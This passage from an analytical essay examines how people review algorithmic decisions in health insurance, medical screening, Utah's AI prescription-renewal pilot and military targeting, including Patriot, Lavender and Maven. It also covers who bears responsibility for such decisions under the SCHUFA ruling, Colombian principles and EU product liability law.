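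In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the contract claim matters because plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the AI program to override doctors' judgement, Law360 reports.

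UnitedHealth has since added a defence that the suit improperly challenges government-approved rates. The plaintiffs objected that this came more than a year late, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed it on 1 September. The order also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not certified a class by then, so the suit did not yet formally cover other patients. The 2025 ruling established only that some claims could go ahead, not whether the allegations were true. The internal records would be better evidence if they show how often employees departed from a projection and what happened to those who did.

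In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a program called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for low-cost tests, not AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. If the reported average is right, doctors formally approved the refusals but could not have read the patients' files.

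### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Under the act, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and software may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. Insurers that use an algorithm must ensure that it uses the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about similar people.

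Other states have worded the duty differently. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision against a patient, but it does not stop software from approving care. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's requirement goes further than the Colombian clause, although it sets no minimum time per case.

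These laws might not have helped Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* (Hilton, 2026) reports that an appeals court threw out a separate case against UnitedHealth on this ground in July 2026, though that case concerned marketing rather than algorithms. Federal rules already require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a qualified health professional review any refusal made on medical grounds.

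In January 2026, Medicare began a trial of AI in prior authorisation, the process of approving treatment in advance. The trial, called WISeR, covers six states and a short list of services that officials consider prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. It excludes emergency care. Technology companies screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

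The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse more care. The clinician's review is supposed to counter this incentive, but the same companies arrange it. Medicare plans to run the trial for six years. Having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, would test the clinicians' judgement better than counting treatments would. A fall in treatments could include necessary care as well as wasteful care.

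### Eye screening without a specialist

Some medical software is designed to make the decision itself. The FDA authorised one example, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the images.

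The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes pregnant patients, whose disease can progress quickly, and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The FDA relied on a study at ten primary care sites, which produced these results for the 819 patients whose images could be analysed:

| | Software referred the patient | Software recommended a test in 12 months |
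|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 |

The software identified 87 per cent of the patients who needed a referral. A specialist would see all 238 people it referred and could correct the 65 mistaken referrals. Nobody would check the other 581, about one in 23 of whom needed a referral. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a test a year later may still catch it in time, but a patient with untreated sepsis might have only hours.

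Without AI screening, many patients get no eye examination. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to AI screening at their clinic or referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the screening, while only 22 per cent of the referred group had an eye examination within six months. The trial measured attendance, not effects on eyesight, and most participants were younger than the FDA's authorisation allows. But it shows that requiring a specialist's decision can leave most patients unexamined.

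### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot covers treatment as well as screening. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that a chatbot from the company Doctronic could "legally participate in medical decision-making" about renewing prescriptions. The program can renew about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills and antidepressants, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose, or renew injectable drugs or controlled substances such as opioids.

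The signed contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. Patients prove their identity and photograph the medicine bottle or an old label.
2. The program checks national pharmacy records and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.
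3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back for review. Doctors review less as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. After that, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company would check only 10 per cent of cases.

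The contract also protects doctors from state discipline for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal when they rely on the program and have no contact with the patient. Once advance review ends, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never considered it. The pharmacist would know from Doctronic's required label that the prescription came from an AI system, but could not tell from the doctor's name who had made the decision.

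Utah's AI prescribing pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so the results apply to a system with human review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewing prescriptions in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious.

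A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, after which at least one of the two doctors had approved 97 per cent of all the renewals the program recommended. In about 22 of every 1,000 requests, the program recommended a renewal that neither doctor approved on the information available. In the second phase, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had seen them.

The doctors' agreement is weak evidence of safety because they worked for Doctronic, relied on information the program had gathered, and may have shown automation bias. The state has begun an independent review. In its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah's AI office says it received no reports of serious safety incidents in about the first three months but has no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities.

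Even a perfect record in the first phase would not rule out a serious danger. When no harm occurs among *n* patients, a common approximation for the highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

*highest plausible rate of harm = 3 ÷ n*

For 250 patients, this gives 1.2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice and report every harm. Because doctors approved each renewal in advance, the absence of harm is weak evidence of what the program would do alone.

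In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances had often changed after six months, so a drug that was once appropriate might no longer be. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) gives the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith, speaking personally, added that officials had effectively told the board it had no say.

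The AI office addressed some of these concerns in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. It also wanted Doctronic to drop terms denying liability for malpractice. But it recommended encouraging rather than requiring patients to share their full medical records, because a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate.

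The office argues that ordinary practice is often no better informed, since doctors may approve renewals from a queue with little individual review and pharmacists can already give emergency refills. The comparison is fair, but the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's whole purpose. Its case for leaving records optional is also inconsistent, because it says the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring but proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list.

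### Where the rule's boundary might lie

A negative result from eye screening takes effect without a human decision, so the screening breaks the Colombian rule if a threat to someone's sight counts as a threat to their integrity. The first phase of Utah's pilot complies, at least formally, but its later phases would not. Smith's objection rebuts a possible defense of the pilot, that a doctor made the real decision when first prescribing the drug, because the question at renewal is whether the drug is still right for the patient.

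A more workable boundary would depend on how much time people have to catch a mistake and how severe the harm could be. By that standard, the case for letting software renew prescriptions is better for an allergy tablet than for a blood thinner, though both are on Utah's list. The ban on automated decisions would become part of the risk-based system, with a limit for each use. The Colombian rule could then no longer say that "only" humans decide, and regulators would have to resist pressure to move the limits before they had evidence. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs if the pilot goes well.

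Which decisions are left to software also depends on which answer can hurt the patient. In insurance, the greater danger is usually a refusal, so Texas can let software approve care and still reserve refusals for people. With a prescription, the greater danger may be an approval, and in eye screening it is telling a patient that they can wait a year. In eye screening and the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot, software gives these potentially harmful answers, while people examine the cases it refers to them.

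## What happened when armed forces used algorithms

A clinic can retest a patient a year after its eye-screening software wrongly cleared them, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building. Armed forces also publish much less about their mistakes than hospitals do. The best-documented military case is more than 20 years old, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the most recent one. The important facts in each case are what the software produced, who approved the output, how long they had, and what they could check.

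### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Its computer classifies the objects on its radar by features such as speed, height and path. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it, which makes the operator a human on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order it to fire.

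In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the board of inquiry's findings, which Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, they believed they were under attack because the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

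The crew checked whether the aircraft was friendly by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew could not compare their radar picture with the wider one at headquarters, because the battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived. The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It criticised the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were too broad for the conditions in Iraq, and the crew's training, which had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

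People made this decision, as the Colombian rule requires. But their only check on the computer was a query that a faulty aircraft could not answer, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the computer's mistake.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles also brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile, but Iraq had not fired one. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer was on the loop but apparently believed the battery would not fire without a further order.

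The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. The review found that Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, when people may react too slowly. But Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control.

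Patriots engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a low error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. They engaged eleven objects in total, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18 per cent of the objects they engaged were friendly. The second figure is more useful to a crew deciding whether to fire. The same gap appeared in the traveller-screening program, which had high specificity even though most of its flags were wrong.

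Giving operators more control only partly solves the problem. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for the US Army, blamed uncritical trust in automation and argued that crews needed much deeper expertise to supervise it. An inexperienced operator who is allowed to refuse may still have no good reason to doubt what the screen shows.

### Israel's target recommendations in Gaza

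In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on an Israeli program called Lavender. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza, and *The Guardian* also published their accounts. The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

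According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. The army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. The mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

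If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, although the officers did not say that the army attacked everyone Lavender marked. Checking that a target was male could show that a woman was using the phone, but not that the man was a policeman or merely shared a militant's name, so it missed most of the kinds of mistake found in the sample. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to look at other evidence.

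The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Both accounts of the review could be accurate if units ignored the army's procedures, because the officers described what they did and the army described what its procedures require. The officers had direct experience, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent against military records. The army does not appear to have published its own figures for either. The reports are therefore serious evidence that some officers gave only formal approval, but they cannot establish how common this was.

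The dispute over whether Lavender counts as AI matters less for the Colombian rule, which covers algorithms of any kind. Human Rights Watch has documented several automated tools that Israel used in Gaza and notes that only some of them use AI, but an officer can defer to a database as easily as to a neural network. A critic interviewed by Responsible Statecraft argues that even officers who want to vet the software's targets thoroughly may be unable to, because they cannot trace how it produced them. The critic wants Israel to explain what its human review involves.

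### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, a program made by the company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It identifies and ranks targets, then proposes which unit should strike each one and with what weapon. After a strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

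American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets for American forces in the first 38 days. Just Security reports that the United States selected ten times as many targets on the first day as it could have processed before it had Maven.

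A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people worked at once and planners had selected some sites long before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, but this statement does not specify how much time they have to decide.

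Supporters of the technology also want people to make the final decision. Task & Purpose reports that retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI to help select targets because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, another retired general, distinguishes between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review the intelligence that mistakes are inevitable. If Feldstein is right, software could control much of the process in practice while officially only supporting it.

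Little public evidence exists on Maven's accuracy. According to Just Security, in early tests it identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those tests are a poor guide to the 2026 version, which uses many more kinds of data.

### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on the first day destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, recorded at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States, among the countries in the war, is known to have. President Trump denied American responsibility and said Iran had probably hit the school. Cooper told Congress in May that the attack correlated with a US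 strike, but did not accept responsibility and described the school as part of an active base.

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016. People briefed on a preliminary American inquiry told reporters that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. It was easy to find evidence that the building was a school, because the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing, and recent satellite images showed playground markings.

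The role of AI is less clear. In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings common in war. They said Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets directly.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a similar account, based on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. People would normally have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything looked odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone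 did. On this account, more use of AI might have saved the school.

Later reports described a larger role for Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an October Bloomberg investigation that cited people involved in the military's internal review. They said that records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Just Security adds that, according to other reporting, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

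The March and October accounts can both be true. People may have failed to update the record, and Maven may then have recommended the site based on it. In that case the original mistake was human, but staff may have taken the recommendation as new confirmation that the site was military. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar error with AI predictions.

The evidence that the military relied on outdated data is fairly strong, but the claim that people trusted Maven too much rests on anonymous sources. Those sources were involved in the review, so they are better placed to know what happened than former officials describing normal practice. No one in these accounts alleges that software ordered or launched the attack. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding.

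The official inquiry could settle much of this. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Cooper's command, and lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April, which the command has held since, Egypt Independent reports. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished on 26 November. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A United Nations mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

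The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the military use of AI in Washington on 16 September, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a better source of arguments about human review than of facts about how officers had reviewed the Minab target.

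### Britain's targeting plans

Britain also wants to find and strike targets faster. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web", costing more than £1 billion, that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The military argument for such systems is that an enemy with faster targeting would strike first.

In a November 2026 paper for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raised three concerns about Britain's plans: the loss of human control, the danger to civilians, and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm.

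The ministry can answer the first concern by pointing to its existing, though vague, policy on human involvement in weapons. The failure to record harm is harder to defend because it undermines the ministry's own risk assessments. If nobody records which civilians a strike killed, a project team cannot estimate how likely an AI system is to contribute to such deaths. Faster targeting would make this worse, because more strikes would go unexamined.

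### A supplier's attempt to set limits

Anthropic tried to impose part of the human-decision rule by contract. The military had combined Anthropic's Claude model with Maven in late 2024. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the company refused to drop its bans on using the model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In the dispute that followed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, a competitor.

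The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that commanders answer to elected leaders, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners, and that an army cannot safely depend on a product its maker might restrict or switch off during a war. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agrees that responsibility belongs with the military chain of command but questions how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

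The case for Anthropic's limits is that requiring a use to be "lawful" restricts little where no law covers it. Neither American statute nor the Pentagon's weapons directive requires a person to approve each strike, so a fully autonomous attack could be a lawful purpose. A supplier may also know more than its customer about how its model fails. But that expertise does not give a company the authority to decide how a country fights, and another supplier with fewer scruples could set looser terms.

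The limits were narrower than the Colombian rule. They excluded weapons that act alone, but not software that recommends a target to an officer, so they would not have kept Claude out of the preparations for strikes on Iran even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The Pentagon could also turn to other companies. Its chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration filed in June that xAI's Grok model had contributed to work in Maven that helped direct over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

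By June 2026 the dispute had become a legal battle, and President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 had made it general policy to resist such limits. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes that the memorandum leaves open whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what the military may do with AI. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into a statute, which would bind every supplier and outlast any one contract.

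### Mistakes without a total

These cases are public because something went wrong. Military experts told Albergotti that the United States would have removed the Minab site from its target list if anyone had identified it as a school. If a reviewer had done so on 27 February, outsiders would probably never have heard of it. Case reports can therefore show how review fails, for instance when a crew has no second source of evidence or an officer checks only a target's sex, but they cannot show how often review succeeds.

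One notorious strike among 13,000 targets is not enough to calculate an error rate, because other mistakes may be unknown. Cooper told Congress that military staff had concluded, after a weekend's work, that 38 of 39 reported incidents of civilian harm did not involve American munitions. Independent investigators would need the strike records to test that conclusion. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has cut resources for assessing civilian harm.

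When asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the US defense department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without a record of when AI was used, nobody can compare strikes planned with AI to strikes planned without it.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine decides. Investigators from outside the chain of command could check a random sample of approved targets, much as independent doctors could check refusals in Medicare's trial.

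## Who answers when a person acts on an automated output

An investigation can establish how a strike or a refusal of treatment went wrong, but somebody then has to answer for it. Answering can mean taking the blame, explaining what happened or paying compensation, and one person need not do all three. After a car crash, for example, an insurer pays without being blamed.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

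The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. The argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for that behaviour.

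In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses wrongly. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes do so, and commanders cannot control what it chooses. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

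The Colombian rule puts a person in charge of each decision, but this doesn't close the gap if that person has no way of knowing that the output is wrong. The Patriot crew decided to shoot down the Tornado, but the board of inquiry found that they had followed their rules.

One reply is that developers can foresee mistakes in general even when they cannot foresee a particular one. The maker of the sepsis alert doesn't know which patient it will miss, but knows that it misses one septic patient in five. The maker can therefore answer for the decision to release it anyway. In a related argument, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller hold in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the main moral question about such weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly. This reply works best when someone has measured the error rate, which is seldom true of targeting software.

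Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish several responsibility gaps, including gaps in blame and public accountability. An insurer's compensation closes neither of these, because a family may still want to know what happened and whether anyone did wrong. John Danaher argues, more unusually, that some gaps are welcome because they relieve people of tragic choices, such as who gets the last intensive care bed. Asaro would presumably object that people owe it to the patients to weigh their lives.

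### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite outcome, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", because it protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

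A later case fits the idea, though not perfectly. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

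Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and so deserved some of the blame. Excusing every operator would also give operators less reason to pay attention. But Uber had designed a job that demanded hours of vigilance with almost nothing to do, and prosecutors charged only the driver. Professionals such as surgeons accept responsibility for more than they personally control, which is fair only if they have the authority and time to prevent mistakes.

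Matthias and Elish can both be right. When nobody clearly deserves the blame, an organisation will find it convenient to blame whoever signed, and the Colombian clause guarantees that someone will have signed.

### When guidance counts as the decision

A company that supplies scores can also deny responsibility by pointing to the customer who uses them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her the score and outlined the method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the decisions.

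Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice found that the credit score met all three conditions:

- **A decision:** the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
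- **Solely automated:** SCHUFA calculated the score by profiling, without a person's judgement.
- **A significant effect:** when a consumer asked a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because the agency wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

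Article 22 forbids such a decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data also need suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital whose staff nearly always follow a program could therefore be making unlawful automated decisions even though a doctor signs each one.

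Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The same score could be advice at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, 2023) extends the reasoning to AI, including programs that pick suitable patients for a medical study. It says the person who makes the final decision needs expertise and enough time to scrutinise the output. This is a regulator's interpretation, but under it the GDPR comes close to requiring independent judgement.

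How often people agree with a program is poor evidence of how strongly they draw on it. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer 95 per cent of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in about 90.5 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) even if the doctor never looks at the output. The German court that referred OQ's case had better evidence. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the court observed that low scores almost always led to refusal, even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

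### Proving that the score mattered

People who relied on the SCHUFA ruling then had to prove how a bank had used their score, and German courts disagreed about how much proof they needed. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had been decisive and awarded €3,000 in damages for several violations, whereas higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg demanded specific evidence about the individual refusal.

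Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled much of this question on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that claimants need to show only that the credit agency sent a company their score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency rebuts this. SCHUFA's side argued that banks have a legal duty to assess credit independently, but the court answered that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that cites a rule that only doctors decide.

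The agency must explain its criteria and how it weights them, though not the full formula. It must also explain obviously puzzling results, such as why, in this case, a person's estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent across inquiries from the same bank. But the court found no right under the GDPR to information about the score's reliability. By analogy, a patient could find out why a program rated them as low-risk but not how often such ratings are wrong.

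The claimant has not yet won, because the court sent the case back to Dresden for a new hearing. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also makes the right to an explanation depend on whether the result played a decisive role in someone's decision. The Wiesbaden court that referred OQ's case has ruled that SCHUFA must explain the factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

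In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption because it stops banks and SCHUFA from sending people back and forth, but objects that people can demand a full explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of a score. That objection would be more serious in medicine, where the harm might be a missed cancer. It does not arise in war, because the GDPR does not cover national security.

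### Colombia's presumption of shared responsibility

The Colombian draft addresses the same problem by presuming "solidaridad", or joint and several liability. An injured person can claim the whole loss from any of several parties, who then divide it among themselves. Guío Español's responsibility principle applies this presumption to everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system, unless there is sufficient proof that only one of them is responsible. A patient could therefore make a claim without knowing whether the code, the data or the hospital caused the harm.

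The algorithm layer of the same principle is hard to reconcile with this. It makes designers responsible for an algorithm's results only until deployment. After that, whoever uses the system and makes decisions from it is responsible for the results and their impact. Almost every injury to a patient happens after deployment, so a literal reading would leave very little for the presumption to cover.

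The two parts are compatible if the presumption governs what the patient may claim and the algorithm layer governs how the parties later divide the cost. The practices layer supports this reading, since it calls for restrictions on agreements that limit anyone's responsibility under the principle. Alternatively, designers could answer for flaws that existed before release, and users for what they do with the system. That works when a hospital uses software on the wrong patients, but not when a doctor reasonably relies on a flawed output, because both the flaw and the doctor's use of the output contributed to the harm.

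The first reading is better because it keeps the presumption useful, but Guío Español's text never mentions dividing compensation. The text is also inconsistent about the data layer. Organisations that collect and process data share responsibility for it, and that responsibility can never fall on only one of them, so the exception for a single responsible party does not apply there.

That exception could also create a moral crumple zone. A developer trying to prove that the hospital alone was responsible would point to the doctor's signature, which the safety clause requires. To prevent this, the principle would have to treat formal approval as insufficient proof of sole responsibility.

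Because the framework is not binding, a Colombian patient would have to rely on ordinary law. Under the Civil Code, people who jointly commit a wrong are each liable for the whole loss, and a 2011 consumer statute makes producers and sellers jointly liable for defective products. The patient would still have to prove fault under the Code or a defect under the statute.

### Liability for defective software

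The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software counted as a product, and it expressly includes software, AI systems and updates. The manufacturer is liable even without fault, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

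A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A wrong output alone does not prove a defect, because nobody can expect a diagnostic program to be right every time. A patient might prove one by showing that the program performed worse than its maker claimed, or gave no warning that its data were out of date.

Patients rarely have access to that information, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

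If a software defect and a doctor's carelessness together injure a patient, the manufacturer is liable for the whole loss, though it may try to recover part of it from the doctor. Calling a program a guide therefore gives its manufacturer little protection. The directive does not treat information as a product, but a developer's claim that it sold only information is weak when software generated that information for a particular patient.

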